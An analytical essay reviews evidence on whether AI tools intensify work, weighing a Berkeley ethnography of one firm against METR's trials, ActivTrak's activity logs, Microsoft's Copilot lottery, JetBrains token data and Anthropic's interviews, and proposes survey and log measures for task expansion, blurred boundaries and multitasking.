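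In both rounds of the study, 84% said AI had improved their productivity. Among people who answered both rounds, the share who said it had worsened their mental load, concentration or feedback from their work rose from 14% to 27%. This gives some support to the observation that surprised Ye, that people can feel both more capable and more stretched. But most respondents did not report any such worsening, and average ratings for mental load and concentration were still better than neutral.

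### How well do people judge their own time?

Several of these findings depend on people knowing how AI affects their working time. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, showed that people can misjudge even whether AI saves them time. They recruited 16 experienced programmers, who listed 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The programmers expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks on which they could use AI actually took 19% longer.

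The tools they used are long out of date, so the slowdown can't be assumed to apply to programming in late 2026. Their misjudgement still matters when interpreting surveys of time saved. If Korean workers made errors half as large, their reported average saving of 3.8% could actually be an increase in time spent.

But the researchers calculated the 19% from the programmers' own reports of how long they had spent on each task. The programmers misjudged how that time compared with what the same work would have taken without AI. A survey is therefore more likely to get an accurate answer if it asks how many hours someone spent reviewing colleagues' code last week than if it asks how many hours AI saved.

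METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning group and 4% less for the newcomers, but neither result is statistically distinguishable from zero. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true gain was probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

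Some participants also struggled to report their time because they worked on something else while an agent ran. Ye observed this kind of multitasking too, and it makes even an honest time record ambiguous. If an engineer spends an hour moving between three agents, he could record either an hour or 20 minutes for each task.

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. METR had expected a gap, because people use AI for tasks that would take a long time by hand but are not very important, such as building an interactive dashboard.

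Suppose a researcher uses AI to finish her usual 40 hours of work in 30, then spends the other ten on dashboards and other extras that would have taken her 50 hours by hand. If a survey asks how much time AI saved, she can truthfully answer 50 hours, since the week's work would otherwise have taken 90. But someone observing her for the Berkeley study could also correctly call her busier, because she still works 40 hours and has more projects to look after.

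There are other reasons to be cautious about METR's figures. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, so the respondents may be unusually interested in AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgement, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could check public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

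### Saved time and moved time

A person can also save time by leaving work for someone else. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, analysed a survey of 412 employees at JetBrains, a software company where AI use was voluntary, as it was at the Berkeley firm. In evaluations of two coding agents by technical staff, the median saving was ten hours in the past week. That question covered only the effect of the respondent's own tool, but another asked about material from colleagues that respondents suspected was AI-generated. Of the 299 people who answered, 55% had handled such material, which took a mean of 1.6 hours a week. Team leads were more likely than other staff to have handled it.

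This is the closest survey evidence for the repair work at the Berkeley firm, but the match is imperfect because the question covers any suspected AI material, including documents, and suspicions can be wrong. Subtracting the 1.6 hours from the ten also doesn't give a reliable net saving, because the ten may include time "saved" on work that people would never have done by hand. JetBrains employees gave 44 substantive answers about what they had done only because the agent existed. Of these, 36% described work in unfamiliar code or technical areas, and 25% described tasks they would otherwise have postponed or given to someone else. This work closely resembles task expansion.

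In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026), an independent researcher, proposes a way to account for the time that one person's work takes from others. The title refers to the efficiency engineer Frank Gilbreth, who saved 44 seconds by shaving with two razors at once, then spent two minutes bandaging his throat. Lijo argues that time should be counted until somebody uses the finished work. By this standard, some apparent savings are "moved time", shifted from the person who made a mistake to whoever finds it.

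The calculation for each task is:

net time saved = *s* − *d* × *c*

Here *s* is the number of minutes the first worker saves, *d* is the increase in the share of outputs that contain an undetected fault, and *c* is the number of minutes later lost to each fault. Suppose AI saves a designer 30 minutes on each code change, but 25 more changes in every 100 need repair. The firm breaks even if each repair takes 30 ÷ 0.25, or 120 minutes. If an engineer needs three hours for each repair, the firm loses an average of 15 minutes per change (0.25 × 180 − 30), although the designer would report saving half an hour.

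Lijo's formula compares two ways of doing the same task, so it is less useful when someone takes on a task only because AI makes it possible. If a designer would never have coded a feature by hand, there is no earlier time to compare with. If an engineer would have written the feature instead, the work has moved from the engineer to the designer. If nobody would have written it, the time the designer spends making it and the time an engineer spends fixing it are both added work. Researchers therefore need to ask what would have happened to the task without AI, as well as who spent time on it.

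Even a careful trial can miss time that shifts from one person to another. Lijo reanalysed METR's first trial and found that programmers spent an average of 14.9 minutes fixing their work after a colleague's review when they could use AI, compared with 9.7 minutes when they could not. The difference could be due to chance. The figures also cover the programmer's time but not the time the reviewer spent finding the problems.

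### Questions that could detect the three forms

A survey designed around the Berkeley findings would ask about particular actions and recent hours, and leave the calculation of any saving to the researchers. It could include questions like these:

| Form of intensification | Possible questions |
|---|---|
| Task expansion | Last week, how many hours did you spend on tasks that used to belong to another job, or that nobody did? How many did you spend checking or finishing things that colleagues had made with AI? Which tasks have you stopped doing? |
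| Blurred boundaries | Yesterday, did you type anything to an AI tool, or read its output, during a meal, before you started work or after you finished? At what times? |
| Multitasking | When this message arrived, how many AI tasks were running or waiting for you to check? |

Researchers would have to send the multitasking question to people's phones at random moments during the day, because few people could accurately remember the answer in the evening. The questions about task expansion should also go to people who don't use AI, since they may be fixing work that colleagues produced with it. Researchers should survey the same people every few months and also ask about their total hours, so that they can compare two reports of a recent week instead of asking people to remember last year.

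These questions are easy to write now that Ranganathan and Ye have described the behaviour. Before that, a survey designer would have had to guess at it or wait for someone to mention it in a comment box. The fieldwork also helps with the wording. Prompting during breaks "rarely felt like doing more work", according to the article reprinted by the American Association for Physician Leadership, so the question has to mention prompting because one about working through lunch could miss it.

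## What do activity logs show that the fieldwork cannot, and what do they miss?

Activity logs don't depend on anyone's memory. Software can record every click for thousands of people, including those working at home in the evening, where Ye could not observe them. But the raw record is little more than timestamps and application names, and someone has to decide how to reconstruct a working day from them.

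### From clicks to a working day

ActivTrak, the company that found longer workdays among AI users, installs a program on each employee's computer. According to ActivTrak's *Glossary*, the program counts a person as active while it detects typing or mouse movement. After two minutes without either, it switches to "passive" time, which allows for reading or listening to a call. After five minutes it stops counting. Customers can change these default limits. Each customer's administrators also label applications as productive or unproductive, or leave them undefined, and time in those labeled productive counts as "productive time".

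ActivTrak builds its main measures from these records:

- **Workday span** is the time between the first and last activity on the computer.
- **Focused time** is uninterrupted time in a single productive application, excluding chat and meeting software.
- **Multitasking time** is time spent switching rapidly between productive applications.

In the fictional invoice example, the engineer spends 20 minutes at the product manager's desk on Wednesday. ActivTrak's program would record five minutes of work on his own computer and 15 minutes of break. Software from Teramind, another monitoring company, waits ten minutes by default before it counts idle time, so it would record ten minutes of work and ten minutes of idle time. On Thursday he finishes the repair at 9:15 p.m. If he worked from nine to five and for another 15 minutes that evening, his workday span would be 12 hours and 15 minutes,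 although he worked for only eight hours and 15 minutes.

### Two analyses from a monitoring company

ActivTrak's annual workplace report (2026) covers 443 million hours of activity by 163,638 employees at 1,111 organisations between 2023 and 2025. The average workday fell from 8 hours 53 minutes to 8 hours 44 minutes, while productive time rose by 19 minutes to 6 hours 36 minutes. ActivTrak concludes that work has become denser, which is part of what Ranganathan and Ye mean by intensification. But productive time would also rise if administrators relabelled previously undefined applications as productive. AI tools alone could not account for much of the increase, because they took up 0.8% of total hours in 2025, or about four minutes of an eight-hour day.

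ActivTrak also compared the activity of 10,584 people at 376 companies in the 180 days before and after they adopted AI. Time spent on email rose by 104% and on chat by 145%, and every category of work that ActivTrak measured rose by at least 27%.

These increases are too large to be a believable effect of AI. If the categories covered the whole productive day, the increases would have stretched a day of 6 hours 17 minutes (the 2023 average) to about eight hours. Yet across the full dataset, productive time rose by only 5% while the share of employees using AI rose from 53% to 80%. In ActivTrak's before-and-after figures, collaboration time, which the company defines as time in chat and meeting software, also rose by 5%. That is hard to reconcile with a 145% rise in chat, unless chat had been a tiny part of collaboration or the program counted most of the new chat as multitasking.

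New employees may explain some of the increase. Someone who joined a company three months before first using AI would have no activity for half of the "before" period and probably little email in the rest. A promotion or a big project could have a similar effect. ActivTrak does not say whether it excluded such people, and it gives no email or chat figures for non-users over the same months. It does compare users with non-users on focused time, which fell by 9% among AI users and hardly changed among non-users. ActivTrak's *AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* (2026), the press release for the report, puts the fall at 23 minutes a day. The comparison is better evidence than the email figures, though the two groups may have had different jobs.

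The second analysis, ActivTrak's *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users* (2026), came out on 29 October and covered April to September 2026. It found average workday spans of 8.4 to 9.1 hours for AI users and 7.6 hours for non-users. Gil (2026), in *AI Users Are Working Up to 90 Minutes Longer Every Day*, treated the difference as extra working time. But a span can grow by hours when someone adds a few minutes of work in the evening, as the engineer's Thursday shows.

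Comparing users with non-users is subject to selection bias, and two features of this analysis make it worse. According to Tech Times, heavy users were defined as people who spent more than 45 minutes a day in AI tools, over at least five sessions. That threshold is easier to reach in a long workday. The non-users were also unusual, with workdays more than an hour shorter than the 2025 average for all employees. Some may have worked part-time or done much of their job away from a computer.

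The non-users may also have become more unusual over time. ActivTrak (2025) reported an eight-minute gap in workday length between users and non-users, when 58% of employees used AI. By 2026 the gap was at least 48 minutes. AI may have begun to lengthen workdays more, but the gap would also grow if people with ordinary full-time jobs took up AI and the remaining non-users mostly worked short days. ActivTrak may also have drawn the two samples differently.

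The figures for after-hours work also cast doubt on whether AI lengthens the workday. Tech Times reports that heavy users did 18 minutes more work outside scheduled hours than non-users, and that such work made up 32.3% of their workday, compared with 31.9% for non-users. If ActivTrak calculated these percentages from workday spans, heavy users' days averaged about 8.4 hours, the bottom of the range for AI users. At 9.1 hours, the difference would have been about 31 minutes. People who used AI less would then have had the longest days.

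The same term can have different meanings in the two analyses. The average focus session lasted about 13 minutes in March, but in October it lasted 37.8 minutes for heavy AI users and 48.2 minutes for light users. People's concentration is unlikely to have tripled within a year, so ActivTrak probably changed how it measured a session. The difference between heavy and light users may still be real, but comparing the October figures with those from March would be unreliable.

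ActivTrak sells software for measuring how AI affects work, and its March report says that closing the "AI measurement gap" is the main challenge for company leaders. This commercial interest doesn't make the data wrong, but it is a reason to check which results the company emphasises. *ActivTrak CEO* (Farris, 2026), a Fortune commentary by the company's chief executive, draws on a further analysis of 120,620 employees. The March report also says that the share of employees at risk of burnout fell by 22%, to 5%, which fits poorly with overwork. However, ActivTrak defines that risk as spending more than 75% of one's time above the employer's target for productive hours, so an exhausted employee who meets the target exactly would not count.

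### Microsoft's lottery

Microsoft ran an experiment that largely avoids the selection problem. Its Copilot assistant summarises and drafts text inside programs such as Outlook, Word and Teams. When the experiment began in September 2023, a firm could buy at most 300 licences. Participating firms nominated at least twice as many workers as they had licences to give out, and a lottery decided who received one. The researchers used Microsoft's activity logs to compare the workers who were given licences with those who were not.

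*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a first paper on more than 6,000 workers at 56 firms, reports that people with a licence spent 12 minutes less each week reading email than those without one. Those who actually used Copilot saved about half an hour a week and completed Word documents 12% faster, or almost a day sooner.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a later paper covering 7,137 workers at 66 firms, reports that regular users spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a fall of 31%. This is about seven times the saving in the first paper, mainly because the researchers measured email differently. The first paper counted only time spent reading messages, which averaged 2.8 hours a week. The later one counted "sessions", which continue through gaps of up to 15 minutes between messages and averaged 11.7 hours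 a week.

Session time can exaggerate how much time Copilot saves. Suppose someone reads an email for one minute at 9:00, another at 9:12 and a third at 9:24. She has read for three minutes, but her session lasts 25. If Copilot's summary lets her skip the second email, the longer gap splits her session into two of one minute each. Her reading time falls by one minute and her session time by 23. But session time also includes time spent writing replies, which reading time leaves out, so the real saving probably lies between the two estimates.

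The researchers also had to estimate the effect of regular use, because the lottery assigned only licences. On average, a licence reduced email time by 1.29 hours a week. The published estimates imply that the lottery turned about 36% of licence holders into regular users, meaning people who used Copilot in at least half the weeks. Attributing the whole saving to them gives:

1.29 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 3.6 hours a week

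If occasional users also saved time, this figure is too high for regular users. The 1.29 hours does not depend on that assumption.

The experiment found little change in the mix of tasks. In the first paper, people with a licence were the main editor of about 5% more Word documents. In the later paper the increase was not statistically significant, and Dillon and colleagues concluded that people had kept doing the same kind of work and had not taken on new duties. That would count against task expansion, but document counts cannot establish it, because the researchers never saw what was in the documents. An analyst who started drafting contracts instead of reports could produce the same number of documents, and a designer who started writing code would probably not do it in Word.

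Their results on evening work also differ from Ranganathan and Ye's. Regular Copilot users spent about 50 fewer minutes a week on email outside their normal hours (the eight hours of the day when each person had been most active before the experiment). They also gained about four hours a week of "concentration time", or blocks of at least 30 minutes without email during the working day. The logs don't show whether people used those hours to rest or to take on more work, and the researchers didn't report total working time.

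Some of the disagreement with the Berkeley study probably comes from the tool. Copilot in 2023 and 2024 could summarise an inbox, but it could not do what coding agents did for the Berkeley firm's staff in 2025. Another reason is that the typical participant had only one close colleague with a licence, so whole teams had little chance to start expecting faster work. Dillon and colleagues argue that people changed habits they could change alone, such as handling email, but not those that required coordination, such as meetings. The effects did not differ significantly for people with more licensed colleagues, but even in that group, only 37% of close colleagues had a licence on average.

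ActivTrak found that email doubled after people adopted AI, which conflicts more directly with Microsoft's finding that it fell. Microsoft also has a commercial interest, since it sells Copilot and employed most of the researchers. But because its experiment used a lottery, it is much better evidence about whether an AI assistant causes people to spend more time on email. The experiment did not measure total workload, so it does not rule out ActivTrak's or Berkeley's broader claims about that.

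### What an engineer's token spend measures

Companies can also count tokens, the fragments of text that AI models process and providers bill for. Agarwal and colleagues matched the token use of 404 engineers at JetBrains over five weeks in the summer of 2026 with the engineers' commits, which are saved changes to code.

The researchers learned little about output from token use. When an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual in a week, that week had only about 10% more commits. The researchers also sorted weeks into five groups by number of commits, and within each group, a week at the 90th percentile for token use used 39 to 240 times as many tokens as a week at the 10th.

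Up to about two-fifths of token use did not vary with the number of commits. From the logs alone, the researchers could not tell whether this was waste or useful work such as planning and research. The survey suggests it was both. In 89% of evaluations of coding agents, technical staff had used the agent for something besides coding, and in 58% they reported work they would otherwise have skipped. When people described what they had done only because the agent existed, one of 44 said they would have done the work anyway, but more slowly. These figures are self-reported, because neither tokens nor commits show what someone would have done without AI.

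The survey also recorded strain that the logs could not. Thirty-one percent of technical users said agents increased their mental load, while 51% said agents reduced it. One respondent wrote, "I do more, but my brain gets much more tired." The mental load ratings were almost unrelated to the hours people said they had saved.

Because the survey was anonymous, Agarwal and colleagues could not match answers to individual logs. They can't say whether the engineers who used the most tokens were also the most tired, or took on the most new work. Ye knew whom she had interviewed and observed, so she could make these links for individuals, though for far fewer people. Agarwal and colleagues' token records begin after the engineers got AI tools, so the records can't show how the workload changed when the tools arrived.

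### Reading messages and counting them

Ranganathan and Ye apparently read the firm's message channels rather than logging them automatically. An ethnographer reading a thread can see that an engineer is correcting a designer's code, and perhaps that the designer asked for help. ActivTrak's program would record only that the engineer had a chat application open. Microsoft's researchers collected no message content, to protect privacy.

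A count of messages includes the many evenings when nobody wrote anything, which someone who reads channels for eight months will probably remember less well than a tense exchange at ten at night. If the Berkeley firm still has its old messages, it could give Ranganathan and Ye just the time of each message and the sender's job function. They could then test whether evening messages became more common after AI arrived, and use the threads they had read to investigate why.

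The table suggests how researchers could look for each form of intensification in logs, and what they would miss.

| Form of intensification | Possible log measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Task expansion | Code changes submitted by people outside engineering, and engineers' comments on those changes | Who asked for the task, whether anyone would have done it without AI, and help that an engineer gives at a colleague's desk |
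| Blurred boundaries | Prompts and messages sent at lunch, in the evening or early in the morning | Whether a lunchtime prompt felt like work, why someone was working late, and prompts typed on a personal phone |
| Multitasking | AI agent sessions that overlap, and switches between applications per hour | Whether the person was watching the agents, and how tiring it was |

Logs are most useful for showing when people work. Microsoft reports from its own telemetry that 29% of active workers are back in their inboxes by 10 p.m., a figure no ethnographer could obtain. It also acknowledges that people can experience working late differently. One person may be catching up after an afternoon with their children, while another may have been working since breakfast.

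Agents make the timestamps harder to interpret, because an agent can call an AI model many times after a single instruction. If an engineer starts a job at 5:55 p.m. and goes home, the token log may show activity until 8 p.m. To measure evening work, a researcher would have to count only the instructions people typed.

Application switches are a poor measure of multitasking for a similar reason. Tech Times reports that people whose AI tools were built into their main work application switched 0.6 times an hour, compared with 1.7 to 4.2 times for people who used AI in a browser. A firm that replaced browser chatbots with built-in ones could appear to have reduced multitasking even if its staff kept just as many tasks going. Under ActivTrak's definition, an engineer who supervised three agents without leaving a coding application would be doing focused work.

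## How far do the findings reach beyond this firm?

Ranganathan and Ye mostly describe one firm, but they also generalise in the text that the American Association for Physician Leadership reprints. Unless companies set norms, they write, "the natural tendency of AI-assisted work is not contraction but intensification." This could mean that AI intensifies work at most companies, or that it sets off a process that adds work wherever certain conditions hold. One firm can be good evidence that such a process exists, but it is almost no evidence of how common intensification is.

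### What one firm can show

If a researcher had picked one firm at random from all American companies that use AI and found the pattern there, she could conclude, by the usual 95% standard, only that at least 5% of those companies have it. Even if the share were just 5%, she would have had a one-in-20 chance of picking a company with the pattern. If she had picked 58 companies at random and found the pattern in two-thirds of them, she could estimate the true share to within about 12 percentage points. Ranganathan and Ye have not said how they came to study this firm, and presumably they did not pick it at random, so their result does not support even the conclusion that at least 5% of companies have the pattern.

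In *How Many Cases Do I Need?* (2009), the sociologist Mario Luis Small warned ethnographers against imitating surveys. Under what he calls sampling logic, a researcher fixes the number of cases in advance, selects them to represent a population and asks the same questions about each. A researcher using case logic studies one case, works out an explanation and chooses the next case to test or improve it. After the firm in the Berkeley study, for example, she might look for a company where designers use AI just as much but only engineers can submit code. If the engineers there do no more repair work than before, the extra work at the first firm probably depended partly on open access to the code.

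Small also thought ethnographers were better placed to say under what conditions something happens than to make claims about every case of a type. The claim that AI intensifies work at technology firms would need evidence from many firms. One firm is enough to suggest that specialists spend more time checking work when colleagues who don't know the field can submit it, and a study of a second firm could test this.

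Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies planning and large projects, argued in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* (2006) that a single case can support a broad conclusion if the researcher chooses it well. In one of his examples, a clinic that wanted to know whether organic solvents caused brain damage in workers studied a workplace that followed all the safety rules. If people suffered damage even there, people at less careful workplaces probably did too.

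Designers and product managers at a software company work close to the code and know roughly what engineers do, so they are among the people most likely to start coding with AI. Ye's finding of task expansion at the firm in the Berkeley study is therefore weak evidence about whether it happens at a bank or a hospital. If Ye had found none, that would have been a reason to doubt that it happens elsewhere.

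The firm is a better test of whether AI gives people time back. Its staff had paid tools and, apparently, some freedom over how to spend any time they saved, yet several told Ye they were no less busy. People with worse tools and less freedom might get even less time back. But that follows only if the staff wanted free time, and ambitious people at a small technology company may be less inclined than most to take it.

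Another objection is that a study of one firm cannot show which findings are general and which are particular to that firm. Suppose the founder answers messages at midnight, and the engineers usually fix a colleague's bad code instead of sending it back. Either habit could explain much of what Ye saw. If some teams sent code back, she could compare them with the others, but she could not make such a comparison for the founder's influence because it reached everyone.

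Willison, the developer who wrote about the article the day it appeared, recognised the effect in his own work and finds the productivity boost from AI "exhausting". His reaction is weak evidence that the strain does not depend on one firm's customs. Developers who didn't recognise the effect had less reason to post about it, so reactions like his can't show how common it is.

### Where the same process is plausible

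The extra work at the firm seems to have depended on four conditions:

1. Staff could attempt one another's tasks.
2. There was always more work worth doing.
3. People largely decided for themselves what to do with the time they saved.
4. Colleagues could see one another's output, so one person's speed could change what others expected.

Consultancies, marketing agencies and university research groups often meet all four conditions, so the process is plausible there too. It may also occur in large firms. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) describes a Fortune 500 insurance company that built an internal AI platform in 2023, gave employees a ten-minute tutorial and left them to find their own uses for it. Thousands of employees were soon using the platform.

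The process should weaken where the employer fixes the tasks. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that one company in Anthropic's interview study deployed an AI agent to check documents against its approval rules and cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (Huxiu, 2026), a Chinese account of the study, adds that managers struggled to persuade existing reviewers to take on twice the load. Some reviewers could finish a document in two minutes, while others still took more than ten. Managers considered offering gift cards to speed them up.

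These reviewers had little reason to volunteer for extra documents, since each was much like the last. Their work may still intensify, because the company has planned for a much smaller team than it would otherwise have needed. But the pressure would then come from management's staffing decisions rather than workers' own initiative.

Licensing requirements also limit task expansion. A hospital receptionist who learns the right dosage from an AI model still can't prescribe the drug. But unlicensed staff can draft work that a licensed person has to check, so specialists could have more to check, as the engineers did. For example, Huxiu describes a legal assistant who used AI to draft lawyers' letters so well that two partners asked him how he wrote his prompts. If his colleagues tried the same thing and wrote worse letters, the lawyers would have to correct the drafts.

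In hospitals, AI might even reduce evening work. Armstrong and Shah report that doctors were already spending "pajama time" on patient records and messages, and long shift handovers often made nurses late getting home. Hospitals adopted AI tools to draft notes and summarise records for handovers. Both uses grew beyond the trial stage, although Armstrong and Shah give no figures for hours saved.

Hourly pay should discourage work from spreading into the evening. In the United States, employers must generally pay hourly staff for all the time they work, and at a higher rate beyond 40 hours a week, so they have a reason to forbid staff from using AI for work after hours. Work could still become more intense during paid hours. Billing clients by the hour is different, because a lawyer with a target for billable hours who halves the time she needs for a contract has to find twice as many contracts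 to meet the target. These are predictions from the four conditions, and a study of hourly and salaried staff at the same employer could test them.

### Many firms visited briefly

For the study that includes the document reviewers, Anthropic's economists chose a varied set of companies. They included law firms, hedge funds, trucking companies and century-old businesses, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet — It's Just Slowing Hiring*. The interviewers heard about task expansion in many of these settings. Sales, operations and finance staff were building software tools that had once needed a developer. A chemical plant quality inspector with no programming experience built a program to monitor filtration. Huxiu reports that some novices like him did not know they were working in Python, a common programming language, until Claude told them.

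They also heard complaints like those of the engineers in the Berkeley study. People at another company spoke of "Claude grenades", such as seven pages of AI-generated instructions that an enthusiast casually sent to the IT team. The sender had spent seconds on them, and colleagues then had to decipher them. This suggests that the burden on colleagues is probably not unique to the firm in the Berkeley study.

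Some companies considered maintenance before building their own software. The operations director of a large law firm thought about building a recruitment tool with AI instead of paying $30 to $100 a month for an existing product, but dropped the idea because somebody would have had to maintain the tool. At the firm in the Berkeley study, designers could apparently start coding without anyone considering maintenance first.

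Of the AI uses for which Anthropic's interviewees said whether there was a benefit and where it went, 55% increased the company's output and 19% cut its costs. Seven percent directly benefited employees, and only 1% gave them more rest. These figures seem to support the claim that AI doesn't reduce work, but they count uses of AI, not people, and employees have good reason to hide time they save. One executive found that staff would not admit how much time AI saved them because they wanted to spend those ten hours a week walking their dogs. A private equity manager suspected that some employees at the fund's portfolio companies were effectively working half days. If these suspicions are right, the 1% figure is too low, and some people respond to AI by working less.

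A researcher who spends eight months in an office is more likely to find the dog walkers than one who interviews their boss once. She could see who leaves early, and people might eventually tell her why. But she might find none in a single office, whereas Anthropic's interviewers heard of such people from more than one source.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the results because it sells Claude. It interviewed only companies that use Claude, so it probably missed companies that had tried AI and abandoned it. Neely calls a vendor's interviews with its own customers "a signal rather than a census". The unflattering stories about grenades and hidden dog walks suggest that Anthropic did not simply collect praise. Its percentages deserve more caution, because they depend on which customers agreed to talk and which uses they chose to mention.

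Armstrong and Shah's study is broader than Anthropic's in one respect, because it was not limited to one AI developer's customers. Between 2023 and 2025, their group at MIT conducted dozens of interviews at more than 20 companies and met representatives of more than 50 organisations. Most were large, established companies in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing. Google partly funded the work. The researchers let the organisations they cited comment on the findings but gave them no editorial control.

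They found less task expansion than either Ye or Anthropic. They came across a mechanical engineer who used AI to program electronics, but say that novices writing code was "not the prevailing use case". This may be because few people at a retailer or an insurance company have reason to write software, or because the interviewees were often managers, who may not have known what their staff were trying. The tools were also older, since companies began discussing AI agents only near the end of the research.

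The companies in the MIT study disagreed about what saved time would lead to. Some software engineers reported finishing a week's work in a fraction of the time, which might suggest that a company needs fewer of them. Other organisations said they would use the time for projects that had been waiting. This resembles the revived tasks at the Berkeley firm, although there individual employees quietly added the work to their own lists, rather than the company deciding to clear its backlog.

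In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched over Zoom as 13 experienced developers worked with AI agents for 45 minutes each and said aloud what they were thinking. They then interviewed each developer for 30 minutes. They observed less than ten hours of work, compared with up to 560 for Ye, but they could see every prompt and ask about it immediately.

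All 13 developers kept some control over how the agents implemented their work. Nine were working in fields they knew, and they carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three who were doing unfamiliar tasks let the agent lead and did not always read its code, though they watched it closely and tested the results. This may help explain the repairs at the firm in the Berkeley study. If even experienced developers read less of the code when they work outside their field, a designer is likely to leave more problems for an engineer to find. Huang and colleagues could not see what happened when someone else received the code.

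They also surveyed 99 developers, who rated their enjoyment of a recent task with agents at 5.1 out of 6 on average. The researchers had deliberately recruited likely enthusiasts. The question also covered only one task, so the high rating doesn't conflict with the weariness Ye heard about work as a whole.

| Study | Workplaces | Evidence | Contact with each workplace or person |
|---|---|---|---|
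| Berkeley study | One firm of about 200 people | Observation, message channels and more than 40 interviews | Eight months |
| Anthropic | 58 US companies that use Claude | 66 interviews | Usually one interview |
| Armstrong and Shah | More than 20 companies, mostly large | Dozens of interviews, group meetings and survey data | Occasional, over as long as two years |
| Huang and colleagues | 13 developers | Observation and interviews, plus a separate survey of 99 developers | About 75 minutes |

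With the same 70 days of observation, Ye could have spent about 17 days at each of four firms. She could then have compared firms with different rules about who may submit code. But two months of visits to each firm would have left little time to watch expectations rise.

### How much has changed since 2025?

When Ye finished her fieldwork in December 2025, running several agents at once was still unusual enough that she told Counts "some even" did it. Agents have since become much more capable, and some employers now rely on them heavily. Anthropic is an extreme example. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many had turned to what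 the company calls "meta-work", which includes monitoring agents and building tools to keep track of them.

*'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions at the company came from agents waiting for a person. The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. This is a more demanding form of the multitasking Ye observed, although the figures don't show whether anyone worked longer hours.

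The idea that people are now the bottleneck also suits Anthropic, which sells agents. Outside researchers questioned the motives behind the employment report and its framing when Anthropic was expected to list on the stock market, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), which relays the Guardian's coverage. Anthropic is also a single firm. In an earlier study of its own staff, from August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, conducted 53 interviews and examined logs of its coding agent. Ye was at the firm in the Berkeley study at that time, so Anthropic's earlier study can't show whether the findings still hold either.

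The Berkeley findings that depend most on the tools are the most likely to be out of date. Engineers' repair work depends on how often AI-written code fails, and better agents make fewer mistakes but also make it easier for colleagues to submit code. If the share of changes that need repair halves while the number of changes triples, engineers have 50% more repairs to make. Agents can also do some of the checking. Anthropic launched a product called Claude Ship in November 2026 that lets agents review, fix and approve code changes, according to Paktechstan, the site that published Faisal's article. The burden on engineers could therefore be much heavier or lighter now than in 2025.

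Multitasking could also increase or decrease. An agent that works for hours without help needs less attention than one that stops every few minutes, but its user can start several more agents.

Workplace norms matter more for the findings about rising expectations and work outside office hours. A better agent can work all night from a "quick last prompt", but whether its user has to read the result before breakfast depends on what colleagues expect. The professionals with BlackBerrys ended up answering email at all hours even though their devices could not write code, which is a good reason to think this part of the process will outlast the tools of 2025.

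Norms can change too, especially when employers make informal habits official. Some companies in Anthropic's interviews have combined the jobs of product manager, designer, developer and tester into a single role. People hired into that role write code as part of the job, so they might not mention coding if Ye asked what they now attempted that they wouldn't have before.
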